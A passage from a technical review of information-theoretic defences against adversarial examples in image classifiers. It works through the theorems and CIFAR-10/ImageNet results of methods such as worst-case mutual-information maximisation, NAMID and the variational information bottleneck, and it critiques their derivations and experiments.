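Low vulnerability is not enough, because an encoder that gives every image the same output has no information to lose and scores zero. The training objective therefore rewards information as well:

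$$\max_g \; I(X;g(X)) - \beta\,\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary principle. Raising $\beta$ lowers the vulnerability, possibly at the expense of information about clean images. With $\beta = 1$, the value that Zhu and colleagues use, the clean term cancels and only the worst case remains:

$$\max_g \min_{X'} I(X';g(X'))$$

The method has the same structure as adversarial training but uses mutual information in place of the classification loss. Zhu and colleagues estimate the mutual information with MINE. For each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, they take seven PGD steps, each about a third of the 8/255 perturbation limit, to lower the critic's estimate. They then update the critic and the encoder to raise the estimate on the perturbed images.

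### The theorem for a one-bit representation

Zhu and colleagues prove a close link between vulnerability and robustness in one simple case. Two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds of points that are mirror images, and the encoder outputs a single bit indicating which side of a plane a point lies on. For the best classifier that uses this bit, the adversarial gap, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, must be small if the vulnerability is low and large if the vulnerability is high.

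The proof omits a factor of one half, so the lower limit in the printed inequality is larger than the upper limit. Restoring the factor swaps the two limits. The statement in words is still correct. For a gap of 40 percentage points, the vulnerability is between 0.08 and 0.37 nats under the corrected theorem.

For real images, the evidence is only correlational. Zhu and colleagues estimated the vulnerability of the logits in several CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some trained adversarially at limits of 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower vulnerability tended to have smaller gaps. But adversarial training could reduce both independently, so the correlation doesn't show that lower vulnerability causes the smaller gap.

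### A ceiling on robust accuracy

The main theorem applies to any encoder and any data with $k$ equally common classes. Its proof combines two standard results. Fano's inequality states that if a guess shares only $I$ nats with the label, it is wrong at least $1 - (I + \ln 2)/\ln k$ of the time. The data-processing inequality limits $I$. The label can affect the guess only through the image, its perturbed version and the representation, so the guess cannot share more information with the label than the perturbed image shares with its representation. Since the attacker may choose the shift that leaves the least information, the adversarial risk (one minus robust accuracy) satisfies

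$$\min_h \mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(h \circ g) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\min_{X'} I(X';g(X')) + \ln 2}{\ln k}$$

Among the adversarially trained networks that Zhu and colleagues evaluated, a DenseNet121 had the highest estimated worst-case information in its logits, at 1.08 nats. With ten classes, the adversarial risk is at least 1 − (1.08 + 0.693)/2.303 = 0.230, so no classifier that uses these logits could exceed 77.0% robust accuracy. In a post about the paper, Zhu gives a ceiling of about 75% for a ResNet-18.

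High worst-case information is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. If the information is low, every classifier on top of the encoder must fail often. Above ln 10 − ln 2 = 1.609 nats, the theorem's ceiling for ten classes exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. With two classes, the right-hand side can never be positive, so the theorem places no limit on robustness at any level of information.

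The ceiling is also loose when there is little information. A representation with none allows 10% accuracy on ten classes, which is chance, but the formula gives 30.1%. Fano's inequality has a tighter form, in which $e$ is the error rate and $H_2(e)$ is the entropy of a variable that takes one of two values with probabilities $e$ and $1-e$:

$$I \;\ge\; \ln k - H_2(e) - e \ln(k-1)$$

With no information, this form gives the correct ceiling of 10%, and with 1.08 nats it lowers the ceiling from 77.0% to about 71.5%. The adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of around 50%, while their ceilings were about 75%. Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight, but the 25-point gap is many times larger than the differences between most defences.

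All these ceilings are estimates and could be too low or too high. If the critic underestimates the information, the computed ceiling is too low and a better classifier could exceed it. If PGD fails to find the most damaging shift, more information remains than in the true worst case, and the computed ceiling is too high. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the 77.0% ceiling is unproven.

The paper's figures suggest that the critic underestimates the information considerably. On clean images, Zhu and colleagues estimated at most 1.25 nats for the logits of networks with ordinary training. The theorem also holds without an attacker, so 1.25 nats would limit clean accuracy to 84.4%. But even the simple convolutional network in their experiments has a clean accuracy of 86.33%, which requires at least 1.60 nats by the tighter form of Fano's inequality. If the worst-case estimate of 1.08 nats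 is too low by a similar amount, the ceiling of 77.0% rises to about 92%.

A network without noise can have infinite information on clean images, but its worst-case information may be finite, because an attacker could in principle move many images onto exactly the same output. PGD is unlikely to find such exact matches, so the true information on the images it produces may still be infinite.

### Two features and a background

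A small example shows the difference between information and accuracy. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each image has two features, A and B, which both equal the label on clean data. The attacker can set B to any value but cannot change A.

An encoder that outputs only A keeps one bit, or 0.693 nats, under every attack, so its vulnerability is zero. An encoder that outputs only B also has one bit on clean data, but an attacker can remove it by setting B to 1 in every image. Its vulnerability is therefore 0.693 nats, which correctly ranks it as less robust than the first encoder.

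If the attacker always flips B, a fixed classifier that reads the label from B is wrong on every image. But B still determines the label, because it is always the opposite, so the information is still one full bit. Setting B to a constant destroys all the information but leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy. The worst attack on information is therefore different from the worst attack on accuracy.

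This difference affects how researchers estimate the worst case. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut that generates adversarial examples with an ordinary attack such as PGD, then selects those with the least information. If the ordinary attack always flips B, the information estimate is a full bit for every candidate, and B wrongly appears robust. Zhu and colleagues avoid this particular error because their PGD lowers the information estimate directly.

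An encoder that outputs both features has zero vulnerability, because A always survives, but its robust accuracy depends on the classifier. The classifier is always right if it uses A and always wrong after the flip if it uses B. Adversarial training can train it to use A.

If the attacker sets B at random, the information in this pair of features rises from 0.693 to 1.386 nats, and everything added describes the attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, analyse this problem for networks that process graphs. Writing $Z'$ for the representation of the perturbed input, they split the information in two:

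$$I(X';Z') = I(X;Z') + I(X';Z'\,|\,X)$$

The term $I(X;Z')$ is the part of $I(X';Z')$ that is about the original input, and the rest comes from the attack. An encoder could therefore have a high $I(X';Z')$ while keeping only information from the attack. Replacing $I(X';Z')$ with $I(X;Z')$ in the bound on adversarial risk makes the bound tighter, but it does not resolve the case of the flipped B, which still reveals the original label.

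An encoder for photographs might keep only the background. If backgrounds vary widely and are unrelated to the class, and the attacker cannot change them, then the worst-case information is high and the vulnerability is zero, but no classifier can do better than chance with this representation. The objective does not favour the object over the background, so it cannot by itself explain why an encoder trained without labels is useful for classification. Tschannen et al. argue that the success of information maximisation depends strongly on the design of the encoder and the critic.

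### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested the objective with a small convolutional encoder that outputs 64 numbers. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, then froze it and trained a classifier on its outputs with labels. The main classifier was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers, and they trained it either on clean images or adversarially. The attack was PGD at the 8/255 limit, and the figures are means over four runs:

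| Encoder | Classifier training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information maximisation | Clean images | 58.77% | 0.22% |
| Ordinary information maximisation | Adversarial | 29.75% | 15.08% |
| Worst-case information maximisation | Clean images | 62.54% | 14.06% |
| Worst-case information maximisation | Adversarial | 52.34% | 31.52% |
| None (whole network trained with labels) | Clean images | 86.33% | 0.07% |
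| None (whole network trained with labels) | Adversarial | 70.71% | 40.50% |

With an adversarially trained classifier, the worst-case encoder improved accuracy over the ordinary encoder by 22.6 points on clean images and 16.4 points under attack. Adversarially training the classifier did not compensate for the ordinary encoder's weakness, as one would expect if its representation loses most of its usable information under attack. Accuracy was lower with a linear classifier than with the MLP, but the pattern was the same. The worst-case encoder reached 43.55% clean and 25.15% adversarial accuracy, compared with 22.79% and 10.28% for the ordinary encoder.

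The classifier's training also affected its robustness. With the same worst-case encoder, adversarial training of the MLP more than doubled its accuracy under PGD, from 14.06% to 31.52%. Training on clean images and stopping when adversarial accuracy was highest raised it almost as much, to 27.53%, with 51.59% accuracy on clean images. The 27.53% may be slightly high because the stopping rule uses the same adversarial accuracy that the experiment reports.

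Zhu and colleagues call the result of 31.52% comparable to that of supervised adversarial training, but it is 9.0 points lower, and clean accuracy is 18.4 points lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unsupervised encoder, which was trained without labels. When labels are available, supervised adversarial training is clearly better on both measures.

Results on other datasets followed the same pattern, but the gap to supervised adversarial training varied. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case encoder with an adversarially trained MLP reached 60.64% under PGD, while supervised adversarial training reached 95.73%. The corresponding figures were 70.44% and 77.59% on Fashion-MNIST at a limit of 0.1, and 40.23% and 65.35% on SVHN at 4/255. The ordinary encoder on SVHN scored 19.59% with and without an attack in every run, which suggests that its classifier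 gave the same answer for every image.

When neither classifier had adversarial training, the worst-case encoder was also more accurate than the ordinary one on clean images, with 62.54% against 58.77% on CIFAR-10 and 74.32% against 50.15% on SVHN. On MNIST the difference disappeared. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that robust information generalises better to new images. Both encoders were still well below supervised training on clean images, which reaches 86.33% on CIFAR-10 and 91.97% on SVHN.

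The experiment used only PGD attacks, with seven steps on CIFAR-10, and no AutoAttack or black-box test to check for gradient masking, so the robust accuracies are upper bounds and possibly loose. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the mutual-information objective from that of training on perturbed images, which only the worst-case encoder does. Another label-free objective, such as a penalty on how far the representation moves under attack, might produce the same gain. Without that control, the experiment shows that adversarial training without labels helps, but not that mutual information is the reason.

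### Later work

Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method's code for an encoder that also hides private attributes. With the privacy term switched off, they tested it on detecting grey hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Robust accuracy was 87% when the encoder trained without labels and 91% when it also trained on them, against 89% for TRADES. They say this confirms that robust representations outperform adversarial training. The evidence is thin, because the encoder leads by only two percentage points, on one two-class task, and only when it also trains on the labels. Their PGD attack used a step size of 0.1, equal to the perturbation limit, so a single step could move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range, and the attack may miss adversarial examples in between.

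They also give a new lower bound on adversarial risk for two classes, $(\mathrm{RV} - I)/\ln 2$, with both quantities conditional on the private attribute. The vulnerability $\mathrm{RV}$ cannot exceed the information $I$, so the bound is never positive and rules out no value of the risk. More usefully, they show that with the privacy term off, an attacker could infer a person's gender from the encoder's representation with 81% accuracy, although the task was to detect grey hair. Like the background example, this shows that the objective does not select for information about the label.

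An upper bound on the adversarial loss would be more useful than a lower bound on the risk, because making the upper bound small guarantees robustness. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) derives an upper bound with two parts, the ordinary training loss of the downstream classifier and a regulariser that depends on neither the labels nor the task. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each image, so the regulariser is a KL divergence with an exact formula. Training can reduce it without a critic, which avoids the estimation errors that affect worst-case mutual information.

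The most direct challenge to the objective comes from a method with the opposite sign. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, train vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In a first stage without labels, the method hides 75% of the patches and perturbs the rest, and the network has to reconstruct the clean image. The loss adds a penalty on the information between the perturbed image and its representation:

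$$\|x - x_{\mathrm{re}}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta;\, z)$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{re}}$ is the reconstruction, and the squared distance is averaged over pixels. Adversarial training with labels follows. Zhu and colleagues maximise the same kind of information that this loss penalises, but the reconstruction term still forces the encoder to keep information about the clean image.

On CIFAR-10, this first stage raised the AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained small transformer from 26.17% to 53.18%, and its clean accuracy from 75.36% to 88.11%. Most of the gain probably comes from the extra training stage, since transformers are hard to train from scratch on small datasets. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet ablation isolates the penalty's effect better. With two-step adversarial training in the second stage, adding the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 36.90% to 38.16% and clean accuracy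 from 69.96% to 70.78%.

The penalty thus added about 1.3 points of robust accuracy, and it helped only at a very small weight. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an even smaller transformer, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.001 reduced accuracy under PGD from 47.60% to 43.17% and clean accuracy from 76.30% to 69.63%. Xu and colleagues measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel-based substitute for mutual information, so their values are not in nats.

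## Separating information about the image from information about the perturbation

When an attacker perturbs an image, the network's output depends on both the original image and the perturbation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the two dependences separately and training the network to strengthen its dependence on the image and weaken its dependence on the perturbation. The method, NAMID (natural-adversarial mutual information-based defence), adds both aims to ordinary adversarial training with labels.

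Let $X$ be the clean image, $N$ the perturbation and $Z = h(X+N)$ the logits that the network $h$ gives for the attacked image. Zhou and colleagues define three quantities:

- The standard MI is $I(X+N;Z)$, the information that the output shares with the attacked image.
- The natural MI is $I(X;Z)$, the information that the same output shares with the clean image.
- The adversarial MI is $I(N;Z)$, the information that it shares with the perturbation.

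Zhou and colleagues argue that raising the standard MI could make the network more dependent on the perturbation. To support this, they attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images against a normally trained ResNet-18 and estimated the MI with a critic trained on clean images and the network's outputs for them. The estimated standard MI was lower for attacked images than for clean ones, but still well above the estimated natural MI of the attacked images. They attribute this gap between standard and natural MI to the perturbation.

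### The decomposition

The central theorem, which they give in a corrected version of the published paper, is

$$I(X+N;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(N;Z) + \Delta_H - I(X;N;Z)$$

Here $\Delta_H$ is the difference between two conditional entropies, $H(Z\,|\,X,N)$ minus $H(Z\,|\,X+N)$. The three-way term $I(X;N;Z)$ is the part of $I(N;Z)$ that disappears once the clean image is known:

$$I(X;N;Z) = I(N;Z) - I(N;Z\,|\,X)$$

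The theorem follows from the chain rule, by which $X$ and $N$ together share $I(X;Z) + I(N;Z\,|\,X)$ with the output. The term $\Delta_H$ corrects for the fact that the left-hand side involves only the sum $X+N$. Zhou and colleagues assume that the three-way term and the difference between the two conditional entropies are both small, which leaves

$$I(X+N;Z) \approx I(X;Z) + I(N;Z)$$

The assumption about the entropies is safe. Zhou and colleagues justify it by noting that they construct the attacked image themselves and so know both of its parts. In fact, the difference between the two entropies is exactly zero whenever both are finite. The network receives only the sum $X+N$, so once that is known, knowing $X$ and $N$ separately adds no information about the output.

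They argue for the three-way term with a Venn diagram in which each circle represents a variable's entropy. They accept that the circles for the image $X$ and the perturbation $N$ overlap heavily, since the attack computes $N$ from $X$. But a prediction is either right or wrong, so they expect the output's circle to overlap mainly with the image's or mainly with the perturbation's. They say the region common to all three circles is small in both cases.

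### Testing the assumption

The following check is not in Zhou and colleagues' paper, and it uses only the definitions above. Suppose that the attack always produces the same perturbation for the same image, as PGD does if it starts from the clean image and the network stays fixed. Anyone who knows $X$ can then work out $N$, so $I(N;Z\,|\,X) = 0$ and

$$I(X;N;Z) = I(N;Z)$$

The term that Zhou and colleagues neglect therefore equals the adversarial MI, which they keep. The approximation counts this quantity twice unless it is small, in which case there is almost no adversarial MI to reduce. In the Venn diagram, the perturbation's circle lies entirely inside the image's circle, so any overlap between the output and the perturbation is also an overlap with the image.

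For a deterministic network with a discrete output, such as the predicted class, the exact theorem then gives

$$I(X+N;Z) = I(X;Z) = H(Z)$$

The natural MI equals the standard MI, whether or not the prediction is correct.

For example, suppose an attack adds a different fixed perturbation to each of four equally likely photographs, two of cats and two of dogs. If the attack flips every prediction, the image determines the output, so the natural MI is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The perturbation also determines the output, because it identifies the photograph, so the adversarial MI is also 0.693 nats. The approximation adds these to give a standard MI of 1.386 nats, but a two-way output cannot carry more than 0.693 nats.

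If the attack fails on all four photographs, the natural and adversarial MI are again 0.693 nats each. The goal of NAMID is to maximise the difference between them, which is zero whether the classifier is always right or always wrong under attack.

PGD usually starts from a random point, so one image can receive different perturbations. For a deterministic network with a discrete output, this changes the result to

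$$I(X;Z) = I(X+N;Z) - H(Z\,|\,X)$$

The natural MI is now lower than the standard MI by $H(Z\,|\,X)$, the uncertainty about the output, given the image, that comes from the random start. Suppose that for a tenth of the images the random start leads to one of two equally likely classes, and for the rest it doesn't affect the output. The difference is then 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.303 nats for ten classes.

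If no two images ever receive the same perturbation, the perturbation still identifies the image, and natural minus adversarial MI equals $-H(Z\,|\,X)$. The best possible value is zero, which a network reaches when the random start no longer affects its output, even if that output is wrong on every image.

Zhou and colleagues use logits instead of predicted classes. Logits are continuous, so the information can be infinite, and the theorem may then involve subtracting one infinite quantity from another. Rounding the logits makes these quantities finite, but the problem with a fixed attack remains.

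This also casts doubt on their first experiment. For a fixed attack and a discrete output, the standard and natural MI are equal, so the measured gap cannot be a difference in true information. Both estimates used the same outputs, and the images differed only by the perturbation. The gap therefore reflects how much the perturbation changed the critic's score.

Wang and colleagues' split of the information avoids the double counting because its second term, here $I(N;Z\,|\,X)$, is conditional on the clean image. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) uses a similar split. It treats the representation of an attacked image as the clean representation plus a shift, and tracks how much information about the label the shift adds to what the clean representation already contains. For NAMID's variables, $I(N;Z\,|\,X)$ is zero under a fixed attack, so training could not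 reduce it.

### Training the two critics

NAMID might still work as a defence, but the decomposition does not explain its effect, which would have to come from the critics and the loss. Zhou and colleagues train one critic for natural MI and another for adversarial MI. Both critics use the local version of Deep InfoMax and the same architecture as Zhu and colleagues'. The outputs come from a ResNet-18 that has already had standard adversarial training.

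Their first attempt maximised each critic's estimate on its own kind of data. Writing $E_n$ and $E_a$ for the natural and adversarial estimates, $h_0$ for the trained network and $\tilde X$ for the attacked images, the objectives were

$$\max E_n(h_0(X)), \qquad \max E_a(h_0(\tilde X))$$

Attacked images had a lower estimated natural MI and a higher estimated adversarial MI than clean ones, as Zhou and colleagues expected. But they considered the differences too small to be useful, so they changed the objectives to

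$$\max\big[E_n(h_0(X')) - E_n(h_0(\tilde X'))\big], \qquad \max\big[E_a(h_0(\tilde X')) - E_a(h_0(X'))\big]$$

The primes indicate that the critics train only on images that the network classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. At the baseline's test accuracies of 83.39% on clean images and 42.38% under PGD with 40 steps (PGD-40), about 41% of images would qualify.

The new objectives turn each critic into a discriminator, a network that separates two kinds of data. Maximising a lower bound on mutual information brings the bound closer to the true value, but each objective also lowers one of its two estimates. A critic can widen the difference indefinitely by lowering that estimate, although real mutual information cannot fall below zero. After this change, the values only indicate how closely an output resembles those for clean or attacked images. They no longer estimate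 information, and Deep InfoMax did not give values in nats even before the change.

Zhou and colleagues compare the two types of critic on CIFAR-10 test images and find that the new one separates clean from attacked images much better. Its objective rewards this separation, so the comparison does not show that its estimates are more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also shift each set of estimates so that the lowest is zero, which hides any negative values.

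For the selected images, every clean output is correct and every attacked output is wrong. This makes the critics' task easy, since the natural critic can separate the two by checking whether the output matches the object in the image. A critic that learned to do this would reward correct classification, which the cross-entropy loss already does.

### The loss and the algorithm

Once the critics are trained, Zhou and colleagues keep their weights fixed and train the final network $h$ with the loss

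$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{mi}}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss. The information loss $L_{\mathrm{mi}}$ is the average over the selected images of

$$\begin{aligned} &D\big(E_n(h(\tilde x)), E_n(h(x))\big) + D\big(E_a(h(\tilde x)), E_a(h(x))\big) \\ &\quad + \lambda\big[E_a(h(\tilde x)) - E_n(h(\tilde x))\big] \end{aligned}$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity. The two $D$ terms make each critic respond to an attacked image as it does to the clean one. The bracket lowers the adversarial score of the attacked image and raises its natural score. Cosine similarity is useful only for vectors, since for two single numbers it is always 1 or −1. The critics' outputs in the $D$ terms are therefore presumably lists of scores, perhaps one per patch of the image, instead of single estimates of information.

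With $\alpha = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the $D$ terms have a weight of 5 in the total loss and the bracket has a weight of 0.5. The $D$ terms resemble the second term of TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under attack. They could improve robustness even if the critics measured something other than information.

Each training step of the final network has four parts:

1. Attack a batch of images with ten PGD steps against the current network.
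2. Compute the logits for the clean and attacked versions.
3. Select the images that the current network classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked.
4. Compute both losses, with $L_{\mathrm{mi}}$ only on the selected images, and update the network.

Zhou and colleagues do not retrain the critics as the final network changes, so the network may learn outputs that score well with these critics without any corresponding change in information. Training a new critic on the finished network could test this, but they do not report doing so.

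Their ablation removes the natural MI, the adversarial MI or the bracket (by setting $\lambda = 0$). They report that each part improves accuracy under PGD and FWA, an attack that uses a different measure of distance between images. In another comparison, critics trained on the difference produced a more robust network than critics trained only to maximise their estimates. The code for *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* includes both types of critic, so others can repeat this comparison. None of these tests replaces the critics with an ordinary penalty of similar strength, so they don't establish whether information is responsible for the gain.

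### Results against adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. Both used the 8/255 limit. Besides standard adversarial training, they combined NAMID with the losses of TRADES and of MART, a form of adversarial training that gives special treatment to images the network misclassifies. All figures are percentages:

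| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.39 | 42.38 | 39.01 | 48.40 | 17.35 | 11.27 |
| WMIM | 80.32 | 40.76 | 36.05 | 47.43 | 16.50 | 9.87 |
| NAMID | 83.41 | 44.79 | 39.26 | 48.41 | 18.67 | 12.29 |
| TRADES | 80.70 | 46.29 | 42.71 | 48.25 | 19.17 | 12.36 |
| NAMID with TRADES | 80.67 | 47.53 | 43.39 | 48.21 | 20.12 | 12.86 |
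| MART | 78.21 | 50.23 | 43.96 | 47.83 | 20.90 | 15.57 |
| NAMID with MART | 78.38 | 51.69 | 44.42 | 47.80 | 21.23 | 15.83 |

NAMID barely reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it raises accuracy under PGD-40 by 2.41 points over standard adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a gain of "5.69%", which is relative to the baseline of 42.38%. Their gains of 2.68% over TRADES and 2.91% over MART are also relative, and correspond to 1.24 and 1.46 points.

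Under AutoAttack, NAMID gains only 0.25 points over standard adversarial training. The standard deviations are 0.51 points for the baseline and 0.56 for NAMID, so random variation between runs could easily explain the difference. Even with five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.34 points. The AutoAttack gains over TRADES (0.68 points) and MART (0.46 points) are also no larger than the standard deviations of the corresponding NAMID results. All three gains are positive, which is weak evidence of a small real effect.

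On CIFAR-10, NAMID thus improves accuracy more under PGD than under AutoAttack with all three losses. Its lead over standard adversarial training is about 90% smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-40. Mild gradient masking could cause this, or PGD could work poorly against NAMID for some other reason. Zhou and colleagues describe their AutoAttack as three untargeted attacks and one targeted attack, while the standard version has two of each, so their results may not be directly comparable with those in other papers. Their baseline is also weak, nearly nine points below Kuang and colleagues' result for the same architecture and training method.

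Results under other attacks support NAMID more strongly. When Zhou and colleagues crafted AutoAttack examples on a separate, adversarially trained VGG-19 network and transferred them, NAMID classified 63.72% correctly, compared with 60.93% for standard adversarial training. They also trained and tested the models with perturbations measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. NAMID's gain over standard adversarial training was 0.69 percentage points under PGD-40 but 3.52 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes an error. They do not report AutoAttack results for the $\ell_2$ norm, so it is unclear whether these larger gains would hold under that attack.

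The best evidence under AutoAttack is on Tiny-ImageNet, where NAMID gains 1.02 points over standard adversarial training, about twice the standard deviation of either method. The gain is 0.26 points with MART. It is either 0.50 or 0.23 points with TRADES, because the paper lists the TRADES baseline as 12.36% in one table and 12.63% in another. The standard deviations are around half a point, so neither the MART gain nor the TRADES gain is clear.

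### Plain information maximisation

The WMIM baseline is adversarial training that also maximises the standard MI on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues based it on the worst-case objective of Zhu and colleagues, but that original method trains an encoder without labels, so WMIM is not a direct test of it.

On CIFAR-10, WMIM's accuracy is lower than that of standard adversarial training by 3.07 points on clean images, 1.62 under PGD-40 and 2.96 under AutoAttack. It is also lower on all three measures on Tiny-ImageNet. The AutoAttack drop on CIFAR-10 is more than five times the standard deviation, so it is much clearer than NAMID's gain. Adding an information term can therefore reduce both clean and robust accuracy.

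Zhou and colleagues conclude that the standard MI makes the network depend on the perturbation, and that separating the two kinds of information solves the problem. But for a fixed attack and a discrete output, the standard MI that WMIM raises equals the natural MI that NAMID raises, so the true MI cannot explain why one term hurts and the other helps. NAMID differs from WMIM in its critics, its selection of images and its $D$ terms, and any of these could be responsible. A fairer comparison would give WMIM the same selection and $D$ terms, then change only the MI estimate.

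### Reducing only the adversarial information

Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, applied the decomposition to point clouds, the sets of 3D points that sensors such as LiDAR produce. Their loss penalises the adversarial MI but does not reward the natural MI. They assume that the three-way term is small, but they also state that the perturbation and the output are both functions of the clean input. In that case, as the check above shows, the three-way term equals the adversarial MI that they penalise.

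They also offer a proof that low adversarial MI limits the damage from an attack. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of half their KL divergence. From this, Darabi and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}_N[\Delta P_e] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(N;Z)}$$

where $\Delta P_e$ is the increase in the error rate due to the attack. The derivation compares the outputs for one perturbation with the outputs for all attacked inputs, when it should compare them with the outputs for clean inputs. Suppose that an attacker adds the same perturbation to every input and the network then always predicts the same class. The perturbation is constant, so $I(N;Z) = 0$ and the bound rules out any increase in error. But with ten equally common classes, the network is now wrong 90% of the time. The bound is therefore false in general.

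Training with the penalty from the start led to what Darabi and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. They attribute it to a conflict between reducing the prediction loss, which requires sensitivity to the input, and reducing the information, which suppresses it. To balance the two, they added a curriculum in which another network adjusts the weight of the adversarial part of the loss during training.

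Darabi and colleagues ran an ablation on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and measured average precision, which reflects how well a model detects objects. Under an iterative gradient attack, the PointPillars model's score for pedestrians was 37.60% with adversarial training, 43.41% with the information penalty added and 51.37% with the curriculum added as well. On clean scenes the scores were 52.89%, 53.00% and 52.73%, so the model became more robust with almost no loss of clean precision. Here the curriculum added more robustness than the penalty did, but they did not test the curriculum without the penalty, so its gain may not depend on mutual information.

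## Compressing the input while keeping the label: the information bottleneck

Zhu and colleagues train an encoder to keep as much information about the image as possible. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, keeps information about the label $Y$ and discards everything else about the image $X$:

$$\max_Z \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The second term lowers $I(X;Z)$, which information maximisation raises. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. The representation $Z$ depends on the label only through the image, so $I(Z;Y)$ can't exceed $I(X;Z)$. If $\beta$ is above 1, the best representation therefore contains no information about the image. For CIFAR-10 and a $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the best representation contains only the label's 2.303 nats.

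Papers differ on which term they multiply by $\beta$. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) point out in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* that Tishby and colleagues multiplied the label term by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their work means weak compression. Here $\beta$ always multiplies $I(X;Z)$.

### The variational bottleneck

Neither term can be computed for a deep network on real photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each with a bound. Its method, VIB, uses an encoder whose random noise keeps $I(X;Z)$ finite. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every dimension of the representation, then draws $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.

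For the label term they use the bound that ordinary cross-entropy training already maximises, $I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\ln q(y\,|\,z)]$, where $q$ is the classifier. The compression term needs an upper bound. By definition,

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{p(z\,|\,x)}{p(z)}\Big]$$

The encoder gives $p(z\,|\,x)$, but $p(z)$ is an average over all possible images, which nobody can compute. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution $r(z)$ in its place, usually a standard Gaussian. This can only raise the result, because

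$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{p(z\,|\,x)}{r(z)}\Big] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \;\ge\; I(X;Z)$$

Combining the two bounds and dropping the constant $H(Y)$ gives the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(y\,|\,z)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big]$$

For Gaussians, the KL term has an exact formula, $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ per dimension, so VIB needs no critic. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.32 nats. VIB's bound is suitable for compression because training minimizes an upper bound on the true information.

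Compression did not hurt clean accuracy in Alemi and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, with features from a pretrained network as input, VIB reached 80.12% accuracy, compared with 78.75% for the same architecture without noise or penalty. VIB's bound on the information was about 45 bits (31 nats) per image.

Alemi and colleagues also reported better robustness. They reasoned that small perturbations are less likely to pass through the bottleneck because each image maps to a spread of representations instead of a single point. On ImageNet, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to try to make the networks classify 30 correctly classified images as "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on all 30 images against the deterministic network and on 17 against VIB, where the perturbations were nearly seven times as large in the $\ell_2$ norm. But all 30 attacks on VIB still changed the predicted class.

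Two of their MNIST results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Switching off the noise at test time did not noticeably change robustness. The models were also surprisingly robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack as $\beta$ approached zero, where there is almost no compression. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of their classifier.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

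Part of $I(X;Z)$ is information about the label, so the original objective penalises some of the same information that it rewards. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the surplus, the information about the image that remains once the label is known:

$$I(X;Z\,|\,Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$$

Substituting this into the original objective shows that, for $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the two have the same solutions:

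$$I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z) = (1-\beta)\Big[I(Z;Y) - \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, I(X;Z\,|\,Y)\Big]$$

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) differs from VIB in how it bounds the compression term. Where VIB has a single distribution $r(z)$ for all images, CEB learns a distribution $q(z\,|\,y)$ for each class, which gives a tighter bound:

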